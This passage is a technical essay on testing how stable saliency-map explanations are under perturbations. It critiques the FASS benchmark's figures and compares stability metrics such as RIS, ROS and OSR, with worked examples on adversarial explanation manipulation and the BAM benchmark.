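For most practical purposes, the benchmark therefore tested only rotation and noise.

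### Checking the published averages

The main paper gives average retention rates of 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure can't be an average over all five perturbations, because the highest rates the paper reports for each perturbation, across all networks and datasets, average only 40.8%. Those rates are 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG.

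Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's supplement shows that the ImageNet figure is the average for rotation and noise alone, while the other two datasets' figures include all five perturbations. Over all five, ImageNet's rate is about 25%, slightly below COCO's 27%, so the paper's own data contradict its statement that predictions were most stable on ImageNet.

The averages for each perturbation contain a different error. The paper gives 30.9% for rotation, which is exactly the average we get by entering zero for all four networks on ImageNet. With the real ImageNet values, it is 49.3%. For noise, the paper gives 34.5%, but the supplement implies about 56%.

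The stability scores are also inconsistent. The paper reports that Grad-CAM's composite score on ImageNet ranges from 0.790 to 0.829 across the four networks, but gives an overall mean of 0.722, which is below that range. The supplement gives the same range and a mean of 0.811. Giving more weight to conditions with more retained pairs can't explain the 0.722, because Grad-CAM scores at least 0.726 for every network under both rotation and noise.

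The paper also says that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but a retention rate below 0.1% leaves fewer than 40 of 40,000 ImageNet photographs.

Those near-zero rates are suspicious. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the rate for the shift to the black strip it leaves at the edge. That strip covers about 9% of the picture, but a 15-degree rotation blackens about 10%, in the corners, and still preserves more than half of the ImageNet predictions. On COCO, the networks have 80 outputs, so even if we paired photographs at random, the predictions would agree at least 1.25% of the time, provided the perturbation didn't change how often each class was predicted. A software error is a plausible explanation, though the published figures can't prove it.

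The models also fit two of the datasets poorly, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar didn't fine-tune them:

- For CIFAR-10, they kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a small perturbation can change the breed and remove the pair.
- For COCO, they attached a new output layer with 80 outputs and describe no training for it. If its weights were random, the maps explain arbitrary mixtures of features, and the layer may have given many photographs the same class whatever they showed.

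They reply that the comparison of maps is unaffected because the same output layer processes both images in a pair. But that layer also determines which pairs are kept and what the maps explain.

The rotation and noise results are the usable part. The supplement's composite scores, averaged over the four networks, are:

| Method | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise | COCO, rotation | COCO, noise |
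|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM is the most stable method and LIME the least for every network and dataset under both perturbations. The ImageNet results are the most trustworthy because those networks were built for that data.

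Rotation does not always disturb maps more than noise does. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP score slightly higher under rotation than under noise. Even on ImageNet, part of the gap may come from comparing maps that no longer line up. The paper's formulas compare the maps position by position without rotating one of them back, although Gajjar's project page, *FASS.app*, lists an alignment step.

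The filter predates FASS. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) requires an unchanged label in every stability formula it gives, and *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) requires one in its definition of an attack. Quantus checks for an unchanged prediction by default when it computes Relative Input Stability, but not Max-Sensitivity. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar write that existing frameworks compute stability whether or not the predicted class changes, which is not true of all of them. The more useful new feature of FASS is that it reports the retention rate beside the scores.

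### Text scores with and without the filter

FASS publishes scores only for retained pairs, so we can't tell how much its filter changed them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report scores with and without such a filter in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, a study of six language models classifying film reviews and news articles. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and altered each in 18 ways, such as swapping letters, deleting words or translating it into German and back. This gave 64,800 cases across the six models.

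The study explained each prediction by removing one word at a time and ranking the words by how far the probability of the predicted class fell. It then measured how often the top-ranked word changed after the text was altered.

| Model | Top word changed, all pairs | Top word changed, same label | Pairs with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100.0% |
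| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

Filtering hardly changed the results because few pairs were discarded. Judging from the figures for Qwen 7B, the top word changed in about 69% of the discarded pairs, compared with 12.5% of the retained pairs. The unfiltered score would therefore have been much worse if the predicted label had changed in a third of cases.

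Changed labels therefore don't explain the large gap between BERT and the bigger models. Zhang and colleagues also say that the instability is a fundamental property of the explanations, but the filter can't establish that. Deleting the word a model relied on most forces the top word to change even if the label doesn't, and BERT and RoBERTa were least stable when words were deleted.

The gap is also harder to interpret because RoBERTa kept its label in essentially every case, even with a fifth of the words deleted. A model that gave every text the same label would do this too, and the study reports no accuracies that would rule that out. The way ties are broken may also favour the bigger models. When several words are equally important, the software can choose the leftmost. If a model is so confident that removing any one word makes no measurable difference, every word ties and the top word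 looks perfectly stable.

### Which images survive

When many predictions change, the retained pairs may be unrepresentative. Images that the model recognises easily are more likely to keep their predictions, and their saliency maps may also be more stable. A less robust model then loses most of its difficult images and scores better on the easy ones that remain.

In an invented example with 500 easy and 500 hard images, the average map similarity for both models is 0.85 on easy images and 0.55 on hard ones.

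| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images retained | 480 | 390 |
| Hard images retained | 420 | 10 |
| Retention rate | 90% | 40% |
| Average similarity | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Model B's maps appear much more stable, but only because the filter removes 490 of its 500 hard images. The two models' maps are equally stable on each type of image.

To remove this advantage, we can compare the models only on images that both retained. Suppose Model A kept every image that Model B kept. The common set then has 390 easy and 10 hard images:

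| Images retained by both models | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 390 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hard | 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All | 400 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The gap between the two models disappears, but their shared average of 0.84 describes mostly easy images. Splitting the average by difficulty makes this clear and shows that the result for hard images depends on only ten of them. Weighting easy and hard images equally is closer to the original mixture and gives 0.70 for both models, but that figure relies heavily on those ten images.

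The tester should define difficulty before seeing the perturbed results, for instance by using a third model's confidence on the clean images. Even then, the ten hard images that were kept may be the easiest of the hard ones. No averaging method can show how the maps behaved on images for which both models' predictions changed.

This problem doesn't affect comparisons of saliency methods on the same model and perturbation. The filter depends only on the model's predictions, so every method gets the same pairs. This is another reason to trust FASS's ranking of Grad-CAM over LIME more than its comparisons of networks. Under rotation, ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 68.3% of its ImageNet predictions and the vision transformer kept 35.7%, so as few as 4% of the images may have passed the filter for both networks. The transformer's slightly higher score for Integrated Gradients, 0.497 against 0.483, may therefore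 come from which images passed the filter.

The same bias can affect a test that increases a perturbation step by step. As difficult images drop out, the average similarity may level off or rise even though the maps of the remaining images are becoming less stable.

### Images that every model classifies correctly

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) ran a removal test on a common set of images. The images show which chips failed on a silicon wafer, and the networks sort the failure patterns into nine classes. A small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, had the best deletion score but the lowest balanced accuracy, 0.80 compared with 0.90 for the two convolutional networks. The researchers wanted to know whether a weaker model could score better simply because it made simpler decisions.

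They therefore repeated the test on the 140 of 198 images that all four networks classified correctly before any pixels were removed. They explained ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all its layers, and the other networks with Grad-CAM. A smaller area under the deletion curve is better.

| Network | All 198 images | Random order, all 198 | 140 common images |
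|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.216 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.452 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.554 |

The order stays the same, and the gap between ViT-Tiny and DenseNet121 grows slightly. This is good evidence that ViT-Tiny's lead didn't come from images that some networks misclassified. Jia and colleagues overstate the result when they say it rules out any distortion from accuracy, because networks that all classify an image correctly can still differ in their confidence and in how they react once pixels are removed.

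The filter also can't correct for a poor replacement value. These results came from setting removed pixels to zero. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, on all 198 images, ViT-Tiny's area rose to 0.693, while ResNet18's was 0.559. This reversed the order of the two models, which had stayed the same when the comparison was restricted to common images.

### The same class with less confidence

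A pair can pass the filter even when the perturbation greatly changes the model's output. Suppose a two-class model's probability for "pneumonia" falls from 0.95 to 0.51. The top class is the same, but the difference between the two logits has fallen from 2.94 to 0.04. If that difference is 0 for the baseline image, completeness requires the Integrated Gradients scores for the logit difference to add up to 2.94 before the perturbation and 0.04 after it. A faithful map may therefore have to change a great deal.

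Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this weakness. They could also have discarded pairs whose confidence changed by more than a set amount, but they wanted to avoid choosing a threshold. They leave the effect of such a rule as an open question.

A tester can at least measure how much confidence changed among the retained pairs. Wei and colleagues calculate the average fall in the true class's probability among images that a model classifies correctly both before and after a perturbation. For a re-explanation test, we can do the same with the predicted class $c$ over the $n$ retained pairs, taking absolute values so that rises and falls don't cancel:

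$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| p_c(x_i) - p_c(x'_i) \right|$$

A high $D$ means the filter kept many pairs whose output changed substantially, but a low $D$ doesn't prove that the model processed both images the same way. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two rings of points and moved some of the points slightly. The predicted class stayed the same for every moved point, but the network's internal activations for some of them now resembled those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such cases, and propose dividing the change in the map by the change in the activations or logits.

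## Matching how much the model's output changes

Two inputs can get the same predicted class even if the model uses different evidence for each. In a two-class task, a model that answered at random would give both inputs the same class half the time. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested how much the evidence can change while the class stays the same. To see what the model used without relying on a saliency method, they built a two-stage classifier for film reviews. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second classifies the review as positive or negative using only those words.

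They then replaced some words with close synonyms, searching for versions that kept the predicted class but changed the model's selection of words as much as possible. For 31.8% of the reviews, replacing 10% of the words was enough to produce a version in which the model selected none of the originally selected words or their synonyms. Replacing 20% of the words raised this to 50.5%. A faithful explanation has to differ between the original review and such a version, because the model selected different words. Since they searched for the worst cases, ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer complete switches.

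A tester can control for the model's behaviour more closely by dividing the change in the saliency map by the change in the model's output, or by using only pairs of inputs for which the model's outputs nearly agree.

### The local Lipschitz ratio

The earliest ratio of this kind divides by the change in the input and ignores the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define it as

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

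Here $\phi(x)$ is the saliency map for input $x$, and $N(x)$ is the set of inputs within a fixed distance of $x$. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A high ratio means a small change in the input can change the map a lot. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, $x'$ comes from the real examples in the test set. The formula doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same.

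The ratio has no ideal value. For the linear model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$, the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so its ratio is 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(3x_1, x_2)$, whose ratio is 3. Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. Multiplying every score in a map by 10 multiplies the ratio by 10 without changing what the map highlights.

The ratio is also unreliable for methods that use random samples. As $x'$ approaches $x$, the denominator approaches zero, but two LIME maps of the same input still differ, so the ratio can grow without limit. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this variation by running each method 50 times on the same unaltered input. On two of their four tabular datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical scores every time, and its ranking of the top features was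 more reliable than LIME's for every input tested. *T-Explainer* (2024) proposes another saliency method and also includes a measure of variation between runs. Testers need to know this variation before they can attribute a change in the map to a change in the input.

### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues wanted a score that takes the model's behaviour into account. They start with the relative change in a list of numbers, dividing each element's change by its original value:

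$$\Delta(u, u') = \left\lVert \frac{u - u'}{u} \right\rVert$$

They then define three scores. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of one of the model's hidden layers and $f(x)$ its logits:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(\phi(x), \phi(x'))}{\max(\Delta(x, x'),\, \varepsilon)}$$

$$\text{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(\phi(x), \phi(x'))}{\max(\Delta(a(x), a(x')),\, \varepsilon)}$$

$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(\phi(x), \phi(x'))}{\max(\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert,\, \varepsilon)}$$

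The names stand for relative input, representation and output stability, but higher values mean the map is less stable. Each maximum covers only nearby inputs with the same predicted class as $x$. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model has a single logit $f = x_1 + x_2$ and predicts the positive class when it is above zero. We explain the input (1, 1) using Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, so the saliency map is also (1, 1). The table compares two perturbed inputs, treating each as the only one tested.

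| | Input (1.1, 1.1) | Input (1.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| New map | (1.1, 1.1) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| Relative change in map | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Relative change in input | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Change in logit | 0.2 | 0 |
| RIS | 1 | 1 |
| ROS, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 0.71 | 141 |
| ROS, $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ | 0.71 | 141,421 |

All the maps are exactly right. In the second case, one feature's contribution rises and the other's falls by the same amount, so the logit doesn't change and $\varepsilon$ alone determines the size of the score. Quantus sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.000001 by default for RIS. Because the formula takes the maximum, one such pair can determine the score for the whole neighbourhood. A tester can avoid this by setting aside pairs whose output barely changes and comparing their maps without dividing by the change in output.

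The numerator can cause the same problem. If a feature's original score is close to zero, a tiny absolute change is a large relative change. This happens in Integrated Gradients when the feature is close to its baseline value. *T-Explainer* also describes an implementation that raises every negative value to the small threshold before dividing by it. With a threshold of 0.000001, a change from −0.5 to −0.6 would count as a relative change of 100,000 instead of 0.2.

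ROS also depends on the scale of the logits. If we multiply all of a network's logits by 10, its predicted classes and the relative changes in its gradient maps stay the same, but ROS falls to a tenth of its value. ROS is therefore safer for comparing explanation methods on one model than for comparing models.

Even without these numerical problems, dividing by the output change makes sense only if a larger output change justifies a proportionally larger map change. That isn't true for a linear model, whose gradient should never change. Dividing can also give an erratic method a good score when the logits change a lot.

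### The test on three tabular datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested six saliency methods and a random control on three datasets: German Credit (whether bank clients are good credit risks), COMPAS (whether defendants get bail) and Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network. They took 100 test examples, made 50 perturbed copies of each and calculated all three scores.

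SmoothGrad was the most stable method by RRS and ROS, with an average improvement of 12.7% over the others. The settings may have helped, because SmoothGrad's own noise was set to 0.05, the same nominal size as the noise used to perturb numerical features. The noisy copies averaged for the original and perturbed inputs therefore overlapped heavily, which tends to make the two maps similar.

All the methods had a lower median RIS than RRS or ROS. This doesn't mean that they were more stable with respect to the input, because each score has a different denominator.

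The choice of hidden layer also limits what RRS could detect. For the neural network, the researchers used the values in the first layer before its activation function. Each value is a weighted sum of the inputs, so its change depends only on the change in the input, whether or not any unit switches on or off. Measuring a later layer would better show whether the network processed the two inputs differently.

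### Output Similarity-based Robustness

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) choose pairs of inputs with similar outputs instead of dividing by the output change. They argue that a small change to the pixels can change the model's output a lot. In one example, apparently based on a single CIFAR-10 picture, the network misclassified about half the copies when uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 was added. With noise between −0.06 and 0.06, it misclassified 85%, though the copies still looked like the original.

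They define an input $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ if it meets two conditions, where $c$ is the predicted class of $x$:

$$|f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert \le \rho$$

Their score, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of similar inputs:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert$$

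A low score means the maps are stable. The similar inputs come from a generative adversarial network, trained separately for each image on about 1,500 identical copies of it. One part of the network generates pictures, and another is trained to distinguish them from the copies. Extra loss terms control the logit and encourage the same predicted class. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

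The researchers wanted a score that reflects the saliency method and not the quality of the model. They therefore trained two models on each dataset, stopping one after only one or two passes through the data:

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | about 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

OSR ranked the saliency methods in the same order for both models on every dataset. An older score, sensitivity, compares an input's map with those of nearby training examples in the same predicted class. Its rankings changed between the two models. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients came last on the well-trained model but fourth on the badly trained one. On the X-rays, Guided Backprop fell from third place to last place.

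A consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct. The OSR formula uses raw distances between maps, so a method whose scores are ten times larger gets a value ten times higher on any model. Differences in scale alone could keep the ranking the same. The true ranking may also depend on the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), the medical imaging paper mentioned earlier, found that different networks appeared stable under different saliency methods, even though all the networks classified almost perfectly.

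OSR also doesn't measure faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues checked this with a removal test similar to Sensitivity-N, which compares summed saliency scores with changes in the output. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by OSR but did worst on the removal test. Integrated Gradients did better on that test despite being less stable.

### How closely OSR matches the outputs

In the published experiments, $\delta$ is 5.0, which allows large changes in confidence. If a two-class model's logits change from 6 and 0 to 1 and 0, the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.998 to 0.73. Kiourti and colleagues chose a high limit so that the requirement to keep the same class would determine how far the logit could move. In practice, their control may therefore be little stricter than filtering by class.

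The printed loss raises a further doubt. If $g = f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde{x})$ is the fall in the logit, equation 4 of the paper gives

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} |g - \delta| & \text{if } g < \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } g \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

A picture with the same logit as the original has a loss of 5, and the loss reaches zero only when the logit has fallen by at least 5. This pushes the gap to at least $\delta$, although according to the text it should be at most $\delta$. The researchers report gaps below $\delta$, not all of them close to it. The other loss terms may counteract this one, or the code may differ from the printed formula.

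The definition also matches only one logit. Suppose the "dog" logit stays at 5 while the "cat" logit rises from 1 to 4.9. The pair counts as matched, with a gap of zero, but in a two-class model the probability of "dog" has fallen from 0.98 to 0.52. This matters more if the map explains the probability than if it explains the "dog" logit. In either case, the network has probably processed the two images differently.

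Finally, the generated images may be out-of-distribution. A perfect generator trained on copies of one image would reproduce that image. The variation must therefore come from the extra loss terms and the generator's errors, and nobody knows whether the results resemble real images. Kiourti and colleagues note that image quality falls as the logit gap widens. A network may respond to the generator's artefacts the same way it responds to grey patches.

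### Adversarial pairs

Researchers who study attacks on explanations have produced pairs of inputs with much closer outputs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and searched for tiny changes that would alter the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted class. The network's confidence also hardly changed. In one example, the network still recognises a trailer truck, but the map now highlights a cloud above it. Even when the researchers raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 at random, the original and new maps shared fewer than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels on average.

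Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new saliency map in advance. For instance, they made a hard-to-see change to a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled the map for a photograph of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six saliency methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's whole list of outputs was about 0.001.

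These results could mean that the saliency method is fragile, because it gives different explanations of what looks like the same decision, or that it accurately reflects a change in the network's gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues favour the second reading for gradient maps. They write that the map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the network itself is fragile.

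An example shows how both readings can be reasonable. The two inputs in this table differ by only 0.01 in each feature, and the function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ gives 1.01 for both. The reference value for each feature is zero.

| Method | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| SHAP | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

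All three methods follow their own definitions exactly. The gradient changes completely because a tiny change affects the output only if it is made to the larger feature. SHAP hardly changes because either feature alone would have produced nearly the same output. Someone who wants to know which tiny changes would alter the output needs the gradient, while someone who wants to know what supports the output may prefer SHAP.

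Dombrowski and colleagues explain the sudden change geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If $n(x)$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then on a smooth surface

$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(x, x')$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area and $d$ is the distance along the surface. A sharply curved surface lets the gradient turn a long way over a short distance. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the surface is two straight lines that meet at a corner, and the two inputs in the table lie on either side of it. Networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, have many such corners.

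Replacing these corners with smooth curves when calculating the explanation largely recovered the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. This suggests that the manipulated maps depended on fine detail in the network's response. However, a smoothed map explains the network's average behaviour around an input, which may differ from its behaviour at that input.

A removal test can help decide between the two readings. In the truck example, a tester could cover the truck in both the original and the altered photograph, then cover the cloud in both. If covering the truck lowers the probability equally in both photographs and covering the cloud barely changes it, the network still relies mainly on the truck. The new map would then be a poor guide to the evidence the network uses, even if its gradients are correct. The replacement pixels can distort this test too, so the tester should try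 more than one kind.

Ju and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity beforehand by using models trained to resist adversarial changes and excluding low-confidence predictions. This makes the model more likely to process both inputs in the same way, but the results may not apply to ordinary models.

### Equal outputs from different evidence

A model can produce identical outputs from different evidence. In the earlier example with $f = x_1 + x_2$, the inputs (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9) gave the same logit from different contributions. If the baseline stays the same, completeness guarantees that the Integrated Gradients scores for the matched logit have the same total. However, how the method divides that total between features may still have to change.

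Internal activations can provide additional information. In Agarwal and colleagues' example of the two rings of points, the activations changed even though the predicted class stayed the same. But a large change in activations doesn't prove that the model is relying on different evidence, because the change may not affect the output of later layers.

Agreement across a whole dataset isn't enough either. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) treats the set of realistic images as a surface within the space of all possible pixel values. It applies a theorem that a function known only on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any choice of derivatives at right angles to the surface. Two networks could therefore agree on every realistic image and still have very different gradient maps, both correct.

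### Finding enough close matches

A tester can look for output-matched pairs among ordinary perturbations, without a generator or an adversarial search:

1. Make several mildly perturbed copies of each image without looking at any saliency map.
2. Keep those for which the explained logit changes by less than a tolerance fixed in advance. Record the changes in the other logits too.
3. Compute the maps for the same class, and repeat the map of the original image if the method is random.
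4. Publish the tolerance and the share of copies that passed.

Matching probabilities alone can miss large changes in the logits when the model is very confident. If the difference between two logits falls by a third, from 12 to 8, the probability of the top class falls by only about 0.0003.

Matching several quantities at once may leave very few pairs. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compares how 135 classifiers respond to changed inputs. The method gradually reveals two versions of an input and records the difference between the model's scores at each stage. On Covertype, a forest-cover dataset, an automatic search found only 11 pairs of cases that matched in both the average size of this difference across the stages and its size at the end.

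Even those 11 pairs matched well only on the average difference. The median relative gap between their final differences was 0.870, and every pair combined models from two families, such as linear and tree-based. You therefore did not claim that the pairs matched on both quantities. The count also doesn't predict how many pairs a saliency test would retain, because each pair consisted of cases from different models, not an original and a perturbed input for one model.

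Matching on one quantity was much easier. In You's separate test on photographs with altered backgrounds, the average response differed by at most 5% in 8,289 comparisons. But the models could still behave very differently in these matched cases. In some, the new background disrupted a correct prediction. In others, it made the model predict the class associated with that background, or it had little effect on the final prediction even though the model was sensitive to other damage to the picture. A tester who needs tighter control can construct the pairs instead, for example by pasting in an object that leaves the output unchanged.

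## Image pairs in which the right change of explanation is known

People who construct their own image pairs can work out beforehand how a correct saliency map should differ between the two images. They need to know which parts of each image the model uses, so they usually have to train or modify a model. The model should also be accurate on both images, so that a loss of accuracy can't account for a change in the map.

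### When the map should stay the same

In the simplest case, the correct change is zero. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added the same list of numbers, $m$, to every input and altered the network to cancel it. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds its weights and $b$ is its bias. If the new bias is $b' = b - w \cdot m$, then

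$$w \cdot (x + m) + b' = w \cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the two networks have equal outputs and gradients on every pair of corresponding inputs. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the saliency maps should be equal too, and call this requirement input invariance.

A single unit with weights (2, 1) and bias 0.5 takes two pixels as input, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). We subtract 1 from both pixels, so $m = (-1, -1)$ and the new bias is $0.5 + 3 = 3.5$.

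| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Output | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The researchers found the same pattern in a network with three layers of 1,024 units, trained on handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.3% with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the altered network had the same accuracy with values from −1 to 0. The gradient and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for both networks. The maps differed for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

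Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline because the researchers used the darkest pixel value in the shifted data. They then made this version fail by adding a checkerboard instead of a constant, since a uniformly black image no longer matched the shifted background. They could also choose the picture that appeared in the map. Shifting each pixel of the input $x$ by $m = \hat{s}/g - x$, where $\hat{s}$ is a drawing of a cat and $g$ is the gradient, makes gradient times input equal to $\hat{s}$. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible, and the maps for the digit still showed a cat. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary, was unaffected.

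### Whether the reference point should shift too

These failures may not be the fault of the saliency methods. In the table, zero means black before the shift and white after it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros therefore compares the input with a black image in one network and a white image in the other. Completeness requires its scores to add up to 2 for the first network and −1 for the second, so both maps are correct.

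If we also add $m$ to the baseline, the difference between input and baseline stays the same and the maps match, whether $m$ is a constant, a checkerboard or an image of a cat. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) states a closely related requirement called affine scale invariance. A feature's score shouldn't depend on its units or zero point, so a temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) demonstrates this on house prices in New Taipei City. Its baseline is the average house, which is rescaled along with the data, and Integrated Gradients gives identical scores before and after rescaling.

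Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods. But they worry that the user has to choose the reference point and often can't tell what a poor choice has done. Anyone would notice a cat in the saliency map of a digit, but a similar error in a map for sound or text could easily go unnoticed.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. They prove that no saliency map can always satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Completeness, in the general sense used here, means that the map and the input together determine the output. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same within any region where the model applies a single linear formula. Their example is a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most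 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). All three points lie in the region where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$, yet the feature with the larger attribution changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$, because the path from the baseline crosses the other region first.

The practical solution is to shift the baseline with the data. Any remaining difference between the maps then comes from how the method handles the shift or from a software bug. If a convolutional network pads image edges with zeros, the padding values must shift too, or the outputs will no longer match.

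Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. The gradient passes automatically because the two networks have the same weights, and a map that never changes would also pass. Detecting such a map requires image pairs for which the correct map changes.

### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a set of pictures called BAM for this purpose. They cut out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests and bedrooms. Each object is between a third and half the size of the scene, at a random position. There are 1,000 pictures for each combination of object and scene, or 100,000 in all.

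They trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same pictures. One learned to name the object and the other to name the scene. Every object class appears equally often in every scene class, so the object contains no information about the scene. The networks' accuracies, in per cent, confirm what each one uses:

| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
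| Scene without object | 9.7 | 95.5 |
| Object on grey background | 93.1 | 9.8 |

With ten classes, guessing would give 10% accuracy. The scene network is about equally accurate with and without the object, so a difference between its two maps can't come from a large loss of accuracy. Between 1.5% and 10.5% of its predictions could still have changed, so Yang and Kim score only correctly classified pictures. The plain scenes differ from the training pictures, which all contained a pasted object, but the accuracy of 95.5% suggests that the network still classifies them well.

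Yang and Kim also report how often the scene network became more confident when they removed the object. Their text gives 86.7% of correctly classified pictures, but their results table lists 86.7% for the object network, for which they removed the scene, and 79.5% for the scene network. They probably copied the figure in the text from the wrong column. Neither figure measures how much confidence rose. If 79.5% is right, confidence did not rise in about a fifth of the pictures, so those pictures provide less evidence that the object mattered less than the scenery it covered.

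### The three BAM scores

All three scores use $g(f, x)$, the average saliency within the object's area for network $f$ and picture $x$. This average is computed after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 and discarding negative values.

- Input dependence is the share of pairs in which the scene network's map gives the area a lower average with the object than without it. The object carries no information about the scene, so it should score lower than the scenery behind it.
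- Model contrast is the average of $g$ for the object network minus the average for the scene network, on pictures that contain objects. It should be high, because only one of the networks needs the object.
- Input independence is the share of pairs in which $g$ changes by less than 10% when the researchers add an object that leaves the network's logits almost unchanged.

Suppose the picture is a bamboo forest with a dog pasted into it, and a saliency method gives the following averages for the area of the dog:

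| Network | Picture | Average in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Forest with dog | 0.20 |
| Scene | Forest alone | 0.35 |
| Object | Forest with dog | 0.60 |

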